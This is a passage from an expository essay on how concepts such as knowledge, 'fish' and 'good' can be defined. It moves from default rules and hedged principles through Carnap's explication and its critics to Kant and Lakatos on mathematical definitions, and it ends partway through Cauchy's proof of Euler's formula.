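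Waismann may have exaggerated how common open texture is. He thought even "gold" had it, since chemists might find a substance that passed every test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. Many philosophers now reply that gold is whatever has the atomic number 79, and that this settles all such cases, whether or not anyone can tell. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* also objects that he doesn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about what we can find out. Perhaps we would hesitate over the giant cat only because we had not yet examined it. This objection is less convincing for "mother", where doctors know all the relevant facts.

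### What can follow the word "unless"

Lawyers work with words whose definitions have open lists of exceptions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called such words *defeasible* in a 1949 essay, borrowing a term from property law. Suppose you accept a seller's offer of a used car, and each of you will give something in return. You have a contract, but the seller can't hold you to it if he lied about the mileage, threatened you, or got your signature when you were too drunk to understand it. Hart argued that students who have learned only the positive conditions for a contract don't understand the word until they also learn what can follow "unless".

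Hart thought it misleading to replace the exceptions with a single further condition, that both sides gave "free and full consent", because that phrase is only a short way of saying that none of the exceptions applies. The same may be true of "luck" in the rule about knowledge. If stopped clocks, hidden sheep and rivals' tricks with orchids have nothing in common except that they prevent knowledge, then "unless its truth was luck" is only short for a list of such cases.

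W. D. Ross had used a similar idea in *The Right and the Good* (1930). In his example, you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way you come across an accident whose victims you could help. Ross thinks you should stop and help, even though you had a duty to keep the promise. He called such duties *prima facie* duties, meaning duties that settle what you should do unless a weightier one conflicts with them. He apologised for the phrase because it suggests a duty that only seems real at first sight. Pietroski's *Prima Facie Obligations, Ceteris Paribus Laws in Moral Theory* (1993) develops Ross's comparison of these duties to physical forces. Gravity pulls on a body whatever other forces act on it, but how the body moves depends on all the forces together.

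Ross had no formula for combining duties like the one physicists use to add forces. Pietroski doesn't think this is unique to ethics. Drinking acid makes you sick and so does drinking an alkali, but drinking both does not make you twice as sick. Biologists also have few general laws for how several causes of evolution combine.

An exception can therefore either outweigh a reason or cancel it. The accident outweighs your promise, but the promise still counts for something, so you owe your friend an explanation. A promise that someone tricked you into making may not bind you at all. Luck is more like the trick, because if the clock has stopped, Ana has no knowledge of the time to be outweighed.

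### Default rules

In 1980 the Canadian computer scientist Raymond Reiter published a logic in which this kind of reasoning has exact steps. A *default rule* in his logic has three parts:

A : B / C

It means "if we accept A, and nothing we accept rules out B, conclude C". The rule about knowledge becomes:

JTB : not Luck / Knows

Here "JTB" stands for "Ana has a justified true belief about the time", "Luck" for "the truth of her belief was luck" and "Knows" for "Ana knows the time". (Reiter called the middle part the "justification", which has nothing to do with Ana's justification for her belief.) We also need a rule without exceptions, that if Luck is true then Knows is false, and a second default rule:

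Stopped : not Second source / Luck

This means that if Ana read the time from a stopped clock, we should conclude that the truth of her belief was luck, unless she had a second good source. We can now work through her case as the facts come in:

1. At first we accept only JTB. Nothing we accept rules out "not Luck", so we conclude that Ana knows the time.
2. We learn that the clock had stopped. Nothing we accept rules out "not Second source", so we conclude Luck. This blocks the first default rule, and by the rule without exceptions Ana doesn't know the time.
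3. We learn that Ana's phone had also shown ten past three. This rules out "not Second source", so we can no longer conclude Luck. The first default rule applies again, and Ana knows the time.

In ordinary logic, a new premise never cancels a conclusion. Once someone has proved that 14 is even, no further fact about 14 can undo the proof. Logicians call reasoning in which new premises can cancel a conclusion *non-monotonic*. In step 2, only our verdict about Ana changes. If the clock had stopped and Ana had no other source, she never knew the time, although it was reasonable to say that she did.

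A strict definition of knowledge could add a fourth condition, that the belief is not true by luck. It would agree with the default rule about Ana once we had all the facts, but we could not apply it until we had established that luck was absent. The default rule lets us reach a verdict on ordinary information, much as a court can enforce a contract without first checking every possible defence. It also differs from a cluster account, which counts features, because under the default rule a single fact can cancel everything in a belief's favour.

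The rule covers only half of a definition. The other half would be something like "a person without a justified true belief doesn't know, unless...". Woozley's student, who was very unsure of her exam answers but got every one right, may be an exception to that half, if being so unsure means she did not believe them.

Default rules can also conflict. Suppose that you should normally meet a friend if you promised to, and that you should normally help someone who is badly hurt. If you can't do both, Reiter's logic yields two acceptable sets of conclusions, one in which you should meet your friend and one in which you should help. Later logicians, such as John Horty, added priorities between rules. Someone still has to supply the priorities, and Ross thought that no general ranking of duties was available.

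### What a counterexample does now

Gettier's story about the ten coins refutes the claim that justified true belief is *always* knowledge, but not the default rule. Smith's belief is true by luck, and the rule makes an exception for luck. Before 1963 a supporter of the rule might not have known about this exception, and the story would have taught it to them.

Holton (2010), in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, separates exceptions from counterexamples by explaining the old saying, in which many people think "proves" means "tests". Holton traces the idea to Cicero's speech defending Balbus, a man from Cádiz whose Roman citizenship was under challenge. Some of Rome's treaties forbade giving citizenship to the other side's people, but the treaty with Cádiz did not. Cicero argued that if those treaties made an exception, the general policy must be to allow such grants, because calling something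 an exception means accepting that there is a rule.

Everyday arguments rely on rules of this kind. Dutilh Novaes (2022) argues in *Two Types of Refutation in Philosophical Argumentation* that people normally treat a claim as good enough if it covers a wide range of cases, even if it has a far-fetched exception. Philosophers have been much stricter about definitions. She attributes this partly to the influence of mathematics, which reached analytic philosophy through Russell and the logicians.

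She distinguishes refuting a person, by showing that their beliefs conflict, as Socrates did, from refuting a claim, by giving a counterexample. A critic who treats Ana's case as a counterexample concludes that the definition is false. Socrates would let the person decide what to change, as he did when Theaetetus accepted the example of the jury. One option is to drop "always" from "a justified true belief is always knowledge" and keep the rest.

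Dutilh Novaes also takes some responses to counterexamples that the philosopher Imre Lakatos described in mathematics and applies them to knowledge. One response is to give up the definition, as some epistemologists did after Zagzebski's argument. Another is to dismiss the case as a monster, which is how Dutilh Novaes is inclined to treat the fake barns. A third is to limit the definition to a safe range of cases, but she doubts that anyone can mark out that range without already having a definition of knowledge. A fourth is to find the hidden assumption that failed and write it into the definition. She thinks epistemologists did this successfully when they noticed that Gettier's cases depend on luck.

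Lakatos advised mathematicians not to dismiss strange counterexamples ("monsters"), but Dutilh Novaes thinks philosophers sometimes should, so that their theories stay connected to human life. This may be a good reason to dismiss the fake barns, but not Ana's case, because clocks do stop and people do glance at them. We need to explain why the rule fails in her case.

Whether a rule is sound depends on why its exceptions occur, not on how many there are. Keeble suggests keeping the word "knowledge" for the large majority of cases, which the old definition fits, and treating the rest as exotic. But most people accept "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus", although only a small proportion of mosquitoes do. The rule "a confident belief is knowledge, unless something goes wrong" fails for gamblers with a hunch, victims of good liars, and people who believe whatever they hope is true. We can explain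 each failure by a lack of evidence or by the falsity of the belief. Evidence and truth also explain why other confident beliefs do amount to knowledge, so this pattern of failures refutes the rule. The explanation of Ana's stopped-clock case, by contrast, doesn't undermine the idea that good reasons usually turn a true belief into knowledge.

### "True except when it isn't"

A defender of a rule can always add another exception. "A justified true belief is knowledge, except when it isn't" is true, but so is any other claim with "except when it isn't" added. Holton states the problem as a dilemma. If "unless" introduces a complete list of exceptions, the rule is exact after all. If it means only "unless there is some reason against it", the rule is trivial.

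Pietroski answers that anyone who uses a clause such as "other things being equal" is committed to there being an explanation for each exception, which cites an independent factor that interfered. Such a factor normally has other effects too, so people can check for it. When Uranus did not move as Newton's theory implied, astronomers suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and they found Neptune by looking where that planet was predicted to be. Le Verrier similarly proposed a planet called Vulcan, but it did not exist. Ana's luck passes this kind of test, because we can find out that the clock has stopped without first deciding whether she knows the time.

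This requirement still lets in some bad rules. John Earman and John Roberts pointed out in 1999 that "round objects conduct electricity, other things being equal" meets it, because whenever a round object doesn't conduct, something about its material explains why. The rule is bad because being round has nothing to do with conducting.

In *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, Väyrynen excludes such rules by asking why a feature counts for or against something. Suppose lying is wrong because it weakens people's trust in each other. Then lying in the board game Diplomacy isn't wrong, provided it doesn't make the players less trusting outside the game. Or suppose lying is wrong because the listener has a right to the truth. Then lying in the game is permissible because the players have agreed to it, and lying to a government death squad is permissible because its members have no right to know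 where their victim is. Each theory implies its own exceptions, so a critic can test it by asking whether those exceptions are the right ones.

Väyrynen was writing about morality, but one can ask the same question about knowledge. Perhaps good reasons turn true beliefs into knowledge because they usually connect the beliefs with the facts. If so, they won't do this when the connection is missing, as it is when the clock has stopped, and nobody has to add that exception separately. But an exact account would have to say what kind of connection is needed, and Goldman, Nozick and their successors disagreed about that.

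Holton's own solution is to add the clause "That's it". He designed it for moral and legal rules, but it also fits the rule about Ana. If she has a justified true belief about the time, *and that's it*, then she knows the time. "That's it" means that no other argument from a true rule and true facts *supersedes* this one. One argument supersedes another if it includes all the facts in the other, adds at least one more, and reaches an incompatible verdict. The argument about the stopped clock supersedes the simple argument that Ana knows, and the argument that adds her phone supersedes the one about the stopped clock. If the clock is working, both of the longer arguments have a false premise, so the simple one stands.

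The clause mentions no particular exceptions, so it is not a list. It is not trivial either, because people often reach a wrong verdict by overlooking a relevant fact, and "that's it" is then false. But nobody can go through every fact and rule to check that the clause is true. Holton therefore accepts that his rules cannot serve as a procedure for reaching decisions, and thinks that people use them to confirm and justify verdicts they have already reached. To apply Reiter's rules, we need only check what we already accept. Holton's clause concerns whether Ana knows the time, while Reiter's logic concerns what we may conclude about her so far.

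Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge use a similar clause in *Principled Ethics* (2006). In their *default principles*, a feature counts as a reason unless something else in the situation explains why it doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), they also make the stronger claim that a wise person can judge reliably in a full range of new situations, and that this is possible only if there are finitely many kinds of reason, and finitely many things that can cancel them, in regular ways.

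If they are right, the list of exceptions after "unless" is finite, and principles without exceptions exist even if nobody has written them out. This is a strong answer to the charge of triviality, but it makes the rule of thumb a step toward an exact definition. Anyone who thinks the exceptions are endless needs a different answer, such as Holton's.

### Features that change sides

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks that even rules with exceptions assume too much. The fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it at a party, a reason not to make it at a funeral, and no reason either way somewhere else. Dancy holds that any reason could change in this way, a view he calls *holism*. Holism is the main argument for *particularism*, the view that good moral judgement doesn't depend on principles. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Moral Particularism*, Dancy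 calls principles "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need.

The American scholar Peter Levine uses love as an example to argue against default rules. Love nearly always matters morally, but in his view we can't tell whether it is good or bad until we know the whole story, so someone who starts by presuming that it is good is likely to go wrong.

In one of Dancy's examples, the fact that something looks red is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. The drug changes which beliefs are justified, but a justified true belief still counts as knowledge unless its truth was luck. That rule stays simple only because it leaves "justified" unexplained, and any definition of that word would have to account for cases like the drug.

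Opponents of particularism reply that what a reason supports can change according to a rule. A short rule covers the drug example: what looks red is red, unless you have taken the drug, in which case it is blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Kant, who arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when it is consistent with the moral law. Holism is therefore compatible with exact principles, so Dancy needs another argument that there are none.

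Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that nobody could learn moral words unless the acts they describe shared some pattern. People learn "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new acts, often agreeing with each other. If right acts had nothing in common that one could describe without moral words, the examples would give learners no guidance about new cases. The same argument applies to "know", which children learn from a few cases and then use with confidence.

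Particularists can answer that learners acquire a sensitivity rather than a rule. The philosopher John McDowell holds that a good person sees what a situation requires without applying universal principles. But as McKeever and Ridge point out, people can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical, and grammar has rules. So if someone judges well but can't state a rule, that does not show that there isn't one.

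The learning argument is good evidence that words like "right" and "know" follow some pattern, but the pattern may be too complicated to state. Children learn English in a few years, yet linguists have not finished writing out its grammar. If the pattern for "know" is also too complicated to state, a court or a research team that needs to define knowledge in a sentence or two would have to leave part of it out.

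## The view that the everyday concept should be replaced by an exact one

A court or research team that cannot state the pattern behind "know" can instead choose an exact concept that does the job it needs. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this method *explication*. Carnap (1950) explains it with the word "fish" in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability*, published in Czech as *O explikaci*.

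People once used "fish" to mean roughly "animal that lives in water", so in Carnap's view they were right to call whales and seals fish. Zoologists later used the word for a narrower class, the cold-blooded vertebrates that breathe through gills. Carnap calls this new concept *piscis*, the Latin for "fish", to distinguish it from the old one. He thinks the zoologists changed a rule of language because of discoveries about animals, and did not refute an old belief about whales. Weatherson, by contrast, thinks that people who called whales fish were saying something false.

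The zoologists could have drawn an exact boundary that kept whales in. They preferred piscis because they could state more general truths with it, since jellyfish, seals and trout have little in common except where they live. Carnap lists four requirements for a replacement:

1. **Similarity.** People can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, though considerable differences are acceptable.
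2. **Exactness.** Explicit rules, such as a definition, connect it to a system of other scientific concepts.
3. **Fruitfulness.** It helps people to state general laws or prove theorems.
4. **Simplicity.** It is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* stresses that all four requirements are matters of degree. Carnap therefore thought it made little sense to ask whether an explication is correct. One can ask only how satisfactory it is and whether another would be better.

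Carnap insisted that one first make clear, by examples, which use of the word one wants to replace. Someone who offers an exact concept of salt, for instance, should first say whether they mean the salt in a kitchen or the salts of chemistry. He complained that philosophers ask "What is causality?" or "What is justice?" and start answering without taking this step.

### What a counterexample can still do

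The everyday concept "fish" clearly included whales, and the exact concept *piscis* leaves them out. A descriptive definition of "fish" that left out whales would be wrong, but a zoologist can accept that people used the word for whales and still keep *piscis*. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, notes that the everyday concept remains perfectly good for fishmongers. It was also good enough for a New York jury in 1818, which decided that whale oil was fish oil under an inspection law.

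The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the ordered pair ⟨*x*, *y*⟩, which set theorists define as the set {{*x*}, {*x*, *y*}}. This definition preserves order, since ⟨1, 2⟩ becomes {{1}, {1, 2}} and ⟨2, 1⟩ becomes a different set, {{2}, {1, 2}}. It also implies that the number 1 is a member of a member of ⟨1, 2⟩, which nobody has in mind when writing down a football score of 1–2. This does no harm, because mathematicians only need the definition to guarantee that two pairs are equal if and only if they have the same first item and the same second item.

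Counterexamples still matter if there are too many of them. *On the universal definition of intelligence*, a 2026 paper, considers defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres. This definition is exact and simple, but it has almost nothing to do with what people call intelligence, so it would not replace that concept.

A single case can also show that a replacement serves its purpose badly. Many biologists now give official names only to complete lineages, each made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. Piscis is not a complete lineage, because land vertebrates descend from animals within it. A lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon. According to a letter in the journal *Inference*, mammals belong to the lineage that biologists informally call fish, so in that sense we are fish. Whales are then fish too, because of their ancestry rather than their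 habitat.

Different purposes can also call for different replacements. Turing's definition of a procedure that a clerk could follow had no serious rivals, but *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) argues that "feasible procedure" is harder to define exactly, and that any exact definition sharpens one use of the phrase but fits others less well. Computer scientists commonly call a procedure feasible if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. This definition counts a procedure that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of length *n* as feasible, even though an input of length 2 would need 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) steps, or some 40,000 years on a machine doing a billion billion steps a second.

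### Knowledge as what one's information settles

The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka published a logic of knowledge in 1962. In this logic, an agent knows that *p* if and only if *p* is true in every situation compatible with the agent's information.

Suppose there are three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Eva has the 1, Tom has the 2, and the 3 lies face down. Eva sees only her own card, so two situations are compatible with her information, one in which Tom has the 2 and one in which he has the 3. He doesn't have the 1 in either situation, so she knows that he doesn't have it. He has the 2 in only one, so she doesn't know that he has it.

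The definition also covers knowledge about knowledge. If Tom has the 2, Eva could have the 1 or the 3 for all he can tell. If he has the 3, she could have the 1 or the 2. Either way, he doesn't know that she has the 1, so Eva knows that he doesn't. The actual situation is always compatible with her information, so whatever she knows is true.

This definition has a surprising consequence:

1. Suppose that an agent knows that *p*. Then *p* is true in every situation compatible with the agent's information.
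2. Suppose that *q* follows from *p*. Then there is no situation in which *p* is true and *q* is false.
3. So *q* is true in every situation compatible with the agent's information.
4. So the agent knows that *q*.

The same reasoning works for several premises together, so agents know everything that follows from what they know. Logicians call this *logical omniscience*. It conflicts with ordinary usage. Suppose Maria knows that the number on her ticket is 8,633. It follows that the number is not prime, because 8,633 = 89 × 97, but most people would say that Maria doesn't know this until she has worked it out or been told. Nozick's conditions had the opposite fault, since they allowed a person to know something without knowing an obvious consequence of it.

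People keep using the logic because they want to study what follows from an agent's information, whether or not the agent has worked it out. In the 1980s the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses used Hintikka's idea to study computers that exchange messages over unreliable connections. In their standard example, two generals camped on opposite hills must attack together, because either would lose alone. They have not agreed on a time, and the enemy may capture any messenger they send.

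The first general sends the message "attack at dawn". He won't attack unless he knows it arrived, so the second general sends a confirmation, but then she doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. Suppose some plan made a joint attack certain after a fixed number of messages. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general must attack even if it is lost, and the plan would work without it. By the same reasoning, the plan would work without the message before that, and so on until there were no messages left, so no such plan exists.

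The assumption of logical omniscience strengthens a result like this, because if generals who know everything that follows from their information cannot coordinate, less capable generals cannot either.

In cryptography it is a serious fault. Some codes rely on a public number that is the product of two secret primes. By Hintikka's definition, anyone who has seen the public number knows the primes, so the code would keep nothing secret. In 1988 Ronald Fagin and Halpern proposed that explicit knowledge should also require the agent to be *aware* of the claim. The mismatch in the case of Maria's ticket is therefore harmless for someone studying the generals, but it gives someone studying codes a reason to change the definition.

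Hintikka's definition is exact only once someone has specified which situations are compatible with the agent's information. In a card game, the rules determine this. But in Henry's case, people who disagree about whether he knows that he is looking at a barn can also disagree about whether his information rules out a fake.

### Good as what one would still want

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a replacement for "good" in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He thought the ordinary word was too unclear to help people choose, and that philosophers should stop using their linguistic intuitions to analyse it. He offered instead what he called a *reforming definition*. Roughly, something is good for a person if they would still want it after repeatedly thinking, clearly and vividly, about all the relevant information available. Brandt called this process *cognitive psychotherapy*,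 and he called the desires that survive it *rational*.

Suppose a student wants to become a lawyer because she thinks her parents will otherwise stop respecting her. By Brandt's definition, a legal career is good for her if and only if she would still want it once she fully understood that they would respect her either way.

The definition omits much of what people mean by "good". It makes what is good depend on each person's desires, so a quiet life can be good for one person and not for another without either being mistaken. It also excludes things that are good whether or not anyone would want them, such as Moore's beautiful world that nobody sees. If a cruel man still wished to hurt people once he had all the information, hurting them would be good for him. Brandt dealt with right and wrong separately, by asking which moral code fully rational people would support for their society, so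 he didn't have to say that the cruel man may act on his wish.

David Lewis and Michael Smith based similar definitions on what people would want under ideal conditions, but they meant to capture concepts people already have. The unseen world and the cruel man are therefore better objections to an analysis like theirs than to Brandt's reform. To criticise Brandt's definition, one has to show that it doesn't help people choose. Allan Gibbard, another American philosopher, made an objection of this kind in 1990. Suppose that thinking vividly and repeatedly about what happens inside people as they digest food would make you lose your wish to have dinner with friends. By Brandt's definition, the dinner would not be good for you, but you would have no reason to care about this when deciding whether to accept an invitation. Brandt's supporters can reply that thoughts about digestion are not relevant,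 but they then need a way to tell which information is relevant without already knowing what is good.

### Strawson: this changes the subject

In 1963 the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication, which replaces an everyday concept with an exact one, changes the subject instead of solving the typical philosophical problem about the everyday concept. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

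*On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder 2018) reconstructs the reasoning from Strawson's remarks on warmth. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that only one of the two people is wrong. So the plate seems to be neither warm nor cold, which is hard to believe. If we replace "warm" and "cold" with "temperature", the puzzle no longer arises, because when Jessica says that the plate's temperature is high and Luke says that it is low, a thermometer can show who is wrong. But we still don't know which step of the original argument was mistaken, or why it seemed right.

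A sceptic's argument about knowledge raises the same problem. The sceptic says that your experience could be a vivid dream, so you don't know that you aren't dreaming, and therefore you don't know that you are sitting in a chair. A psychologist might define knowledge as information stored in a system such as vision. By that definition, you probably know that you are in a chair whether or not you can rule out a dream. But the definition doesn't explain why the sceptic's argument about ordinary knowledge seemed convincing.

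Carnap replied to Strawson that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but crude. Bacteriologists cut thin slices with a microtome, and nobody accuses them of evading the question of how to use a pocketknife. The philosopher Patrick Maher pointed out that this comparison misses Strawson's point, because the bacteriologist wants to know about bacteria, while the person Strawson has in mind wants to know about the pocketknife. Carnap's reply does work for people who want to study the world rather than a word. For example, after astronomers discovered Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, they adopted an exact definition of "planet" that excluded both. They wanted a principled way to classify objects in the solar system, not to solve a puzzle about the old word.

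Carnap also thought that many traditional problems arise from the imprecision of ordinary language, so it does not matter if they disappear. Schroeder and Preston (2019) answer in *Explication, Description and Enlightenment* that a concept isn't defective just because philosophers can find situations in which it causes trouble. Like Rescher, they use the example of personal identity. In some imagined cases it is unclear whether someone is still the same person, but the concept meets our actual needs, so they see no reason to replace it.

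Maher's own defence of explication is that an exact concept can help us learn about the everyday one. If we prove something about the exact concept, we can then check whether a similar argument works for the everyday concept. Schroeder and Preston reply that if the two concepts differ a great deal, the proof will not carry over, and if they hardly differ, we could have argued directly about the everyday concept.

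This dilemma leaves out how hard it can be to find an argument without the exact concept. In 1996 David Lewis proposed that you know that *p* if and only if your evidence eliminates every possibility in which *p* is false, except those we are properly ignoring. Apart from the exception, this is close to Hintikka's definition. In everyday conversation we ignore the possibility that you are dreaming, so the sentence "You know you are in a chair" is true. When the sceptic mentions dreams, we no longer ignore that possibility, and the same sentence becomes false. This would explain why the sceptic's argument seems right while we are thinking about it, and why its conclusion seems absurd in everyday life.

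Pinder uses a definition of this type as an example of a replacement that keeps the original puzzle and might solve it. Such a replacement does not change the subject, but it must again be tested against evidence about ordinary usage. If people don't use "know" the way Lewis describes, his definition doesn't explain why the sceptic's argument convinces them.

### Definitions chosen for a social aim

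In 2000, the American philosopher Sally Haslanger applied this approach to politics by asking what concept of a woman would be most useful in opposing injustice. Her answer, slightly simplified, was that someone is a woman if and only if she is systematically subordinated in society and is marked out for this treatment by observed or imagined bodily features that people take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction.

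An obvious counterexample is a queen whom nobody subordinates. Haslanger accepted that, by her definition, such a person would not be a woman. She was trying to identify a group that suffers a particular injustice, and she thought it would be good if one day there were no women in this sense. An objection that Katharine Jenkins made in 2016 is harder to dismiss. She argued that the definition leaves out trans women whom others do not see as female, although feminists should include them. This counts against the definition even when it is judged by its own aim.

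Haslanger's definition is now a leading example of *conceptual engineering*, the practice of assessing concepts and trying to improve them. In the PhilPapers Survey, 39.5% of respondents accepted or leaned towards conceptual engineering as a method. Haslanger herself warned of the danger of answering questions that nobody was asking. According to the abstract of *The Old Problem Problem*, Strawson's objection still has no fully satisfactory answer after more than sixty years.

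Conceptual engineers often answer that the subject stays the same as long as the concept keeps its function. Belleri, in *'You're changing the subject'*, tests this answer on the concept of marriage, which many people once applied only to a man and a woman. The function has stayed the same if it is to classify unions between consenting adults who commit to caring for each other, but it has changed if it was to classify such unions within a patriarchal system that recognised only heterosexual couples. Belleri sees no general reason to prefer one description. Other replies, which appeal to a shared topic or to the kind of thing the word refers to, reach a similar deadlock.

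Belleri concludes that philosophers may set aside the objection in its current forms, while watching for the misunderstandings that a changed concept can cause. What the person asking wants to know can often settle the dispute. If two men ask a registrar whether they can marry, they want to know whether they can have the legal rights and duties that other couples have, and an answer that uses the new concept of marriage tells them this.

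### Splitting a word into several

Carnap thought that some disputes arise because one word needs two replacements. His best example is "confirm", as in "the experiment confirmed the theory". Two principles about it sound plausible. If some evidence confirms a claim, it confirms any stronger claim that implies the first. If it confirms a claim, it also confirms whatever follows from that claim. Together they lead to an absurd result. Let *E* be "it is raining" and *H* be "the moon is made of cheese":

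1. *E* confirms *E*.
2. "*E* and *H*" implies *E*, so *E* confirms "*E* and *H*".
3. *H* follows from "*E* and *H*", so *E* confirms *H*.

By this reasoning, rain confirms that the moon is made of cheese, and any statement confirms any other. Carnap distinguished two meanings of "confirm": "make more probable" and "make highly probable". Finding out that it is raining makes "it is raining and the moon is made of cheese" slightly more probable, because half of it is now certain, but not highly probable. So step 2 is correct only in the first sense, while the principle behind step 3 is correct only in the second, since whatever follows from a highly probable claim must be at least as probable. Separating the two senses removes the absurd result, and both remain useful.

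In 2011 the American writer Luke Muehlhauser proposed splitting "morally good" in a similar way. He began with the old question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. The answer is yes if "sound" means vibrations in the air and no if it means an experience in someone's mind, and once we have both answers there is nothing left to argue about. Muehlhauser then listed common meanings of "morally good", including "produces the most pleasure for the most people", "accords with God's will", "is what our culture generally approves of" and "is what we would approve of if we were fully informed and perfectly rational". He suggested asking people which meaning they intend and answering their question in that sense.

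Replacing an everyday concept with exact ones works well when two people are using the same word in different senses. But suppose a woman wonders whether to tell her dying father a comforting lie. She learns that the lie would produce the most pleasure, that her culture disapproves of it, and that fully informed people would approve of it. She now has answers to three clear questions, but she still has to decide whether to lie, and she may ask which answer she should go by. She can't settle this by choosing a meaning for "should", because she would then need a reason to choose that meaning.

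Muehlhauser saw part of this difficulty. He imagined Alex, who wants to do the right thing but doesn't know what she means by "right". He thought a good answer would help her understand the thinking that led to her question, rather than dismiss the question as incoherent. That may show Alex what she cares about. But if her brother cares about something else, they can still disagree about what to do even after each understands what they mean by "right".

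### Definitions that keep the praise

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson explained in 1938 why definitions of such words are rarely neutral. Suppose people in a town call someone "cultured" if they are widely read and know about the arts, and admire such people. A critic who cares more about imagination tells them that *true* culture is imaginative sensitivity, though nobody in the town has used the word this way. If people accept the definition, they will start to admire imaginative people instead of well-read ones. Stevenson called this a *persuasive definition* because it changes what people approve of by keeping the praise a word expresses but applying the word to something else.

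Zoologists could stop calling whales "fish" without withdrawing any praise, because the word expresses none. "Good" does express praise, which creates a problem for Brandt. If it still does so after people adopt his definition, they will be approving of whatever desires survive cognitive psychotherapy, including those of the cruel man. Someone who thinks that satisfying a cruel wish is bad, however well informed the person is, would have to give up a moral belief to accept the definition. If "good" no longer expresses praise, the definition is harmless, but calling something good no longer recommends it. Stipulating that "good" means "pleasant" has the same problem.

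Brandt could reply that he recommended his definition openly and gave reasons for it, whereas the critic in Stevenson's town pretended to report what "culture" really meant. Haslanger was equally open about her political aim. Such openness removes the deception, but then anyone judging the definition has to judge the moral case for it. Carnap's requirement of fruitfulness does not avoid this. Zoologists with very different moral views could agree that piscis let them state more laws than the old concept did. But to judge whether a definition of "good" is fruitful, one has to decide which results would be worth having, and people who disagree about what is good will often disagree about that too.

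People can still agree on an exact definition of a word that expresses praise or blame if they need it for a particular decision. European Union statisticians count people as at risk of poverty if their household income, adjusted for household size, is below 60% of the national median. By this measure, if every income doubled and prices stayed the same, the same number of people would be at risk. Someone who thinks poverty means lacking food and shelter would draw the line elsewhere. This disagreement is partly moral, because it concerns who should receive help, but a government can debate it, choose a line for one programme and change it later. Brandt meant his definition to guide all of a person's choices, so people who disagree about what is worth wanting cannot judge it by a narrower purpose.

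## Whether mathematics itself works the way the comparison assumes

People often suppose that mathematicians, unlike statisticians choosing a poverty line, never have to defend their definitions. On this view, a mathematician lays down a definition, which cannot be wrong, and proves things from it. Kant gave the classic statement of this view in his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) and used it to argue that philosophers should stop imitating mathematicians.

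### Kant on made and given concepts

Kant says that a definition must include every feature that belongs to a concept and nothing superfluous, and must not need proof. He thinks that "gold" cannot be defined this way, because one person includes resistance to rust in the concept while another has never heard of it, and new observations keep changing the list of features. "Cause", "right" and "equity" (fairness) cannot be defined this way either, but for a different reason. We use these concepts before we analyse them, so an analysis may leave out something that we rely on whenever we apply them. Many fitting examples make it probable, but never certain, that the analysis is complete.

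People who invent a concept must know what they mean by it, but they may not know whether such a thing is possible, as when someone describes a new kind of ship's clock. Kant thinks mathematicians avoid this problem because they can construct what they define, for example by drawing or imagining a triangle. He concludes that only mathematics has definitions in the strict sense.

It follows that a mathematical definition cannot be false, though it can be clumsy. Kant's example of a clumsy one defines a circle as a curved line whose points are all equally far from a centre, where "curved" is unnecessary because it follows from the rest. In philosophy, by contrast, an exact definition should come at the end of an inquiry, and incomplete ones are useful until then. Kant remarks that jurists were still looking for a definition of "right".

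Most scholars take Kant to mean that philosophers can never define their concepts strictly. Nunez (2014), in *Definitions of Kant's categories*, argues for an exception for the categories, Kant's most general concepts of an object, such as substance and cause. Kant derives them from an account of what it takes to make a judgement, not from examples of their use, so Nunez thinks a complete analysis of them is possible. This exception would not cover "right", which is not one of the categories.

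Kant's contrast explains why one story could refute a definition of knowledge but none could refute the definition of an even number. It also implies that mathematicians never start from a concept people already have, but they often do. Sereni points out that the most interesting mathematical definitions are meant to capture an informal notion, and that people check whether they are too strict or too loose. Turing's analysis of a procedure that a clerk could follow is one example.

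The same thing happens in classrooms. In *Making Mathematical Claims*, Lai (2022) describes asking future teachers to define "triangle", "circle" and "polygon", and then to attack each other's definitions. One group defined a circle as a closed shape with one continuous side that returns to the same point by a curved path. An egg shape also fits this definition, and the students knew without a definition that it is not a circle. Kant could reply that the students were only trying to recover a concept that geometers had already made. The history of the word "polyhedron" is a better test, because mathematicians argued about it when there was no agreed definition to recover.

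### Euler's formula

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces. In 1750 the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler noticed that *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V* is the number of corners (vertices), *E* the number of edges and *F* the number of faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and a pyramid with a square base gives 5 − 8 + 5 = 2.

Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, retold the history of this formula as a discussion between a teacher and a class of argumentative pupils. The teacher begins with a proof published by Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1813 and based on work from 1811. For a cube, it runs like this:

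1. Imagine that the surface is made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a blackboard. The flat network has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 5 faces, and 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
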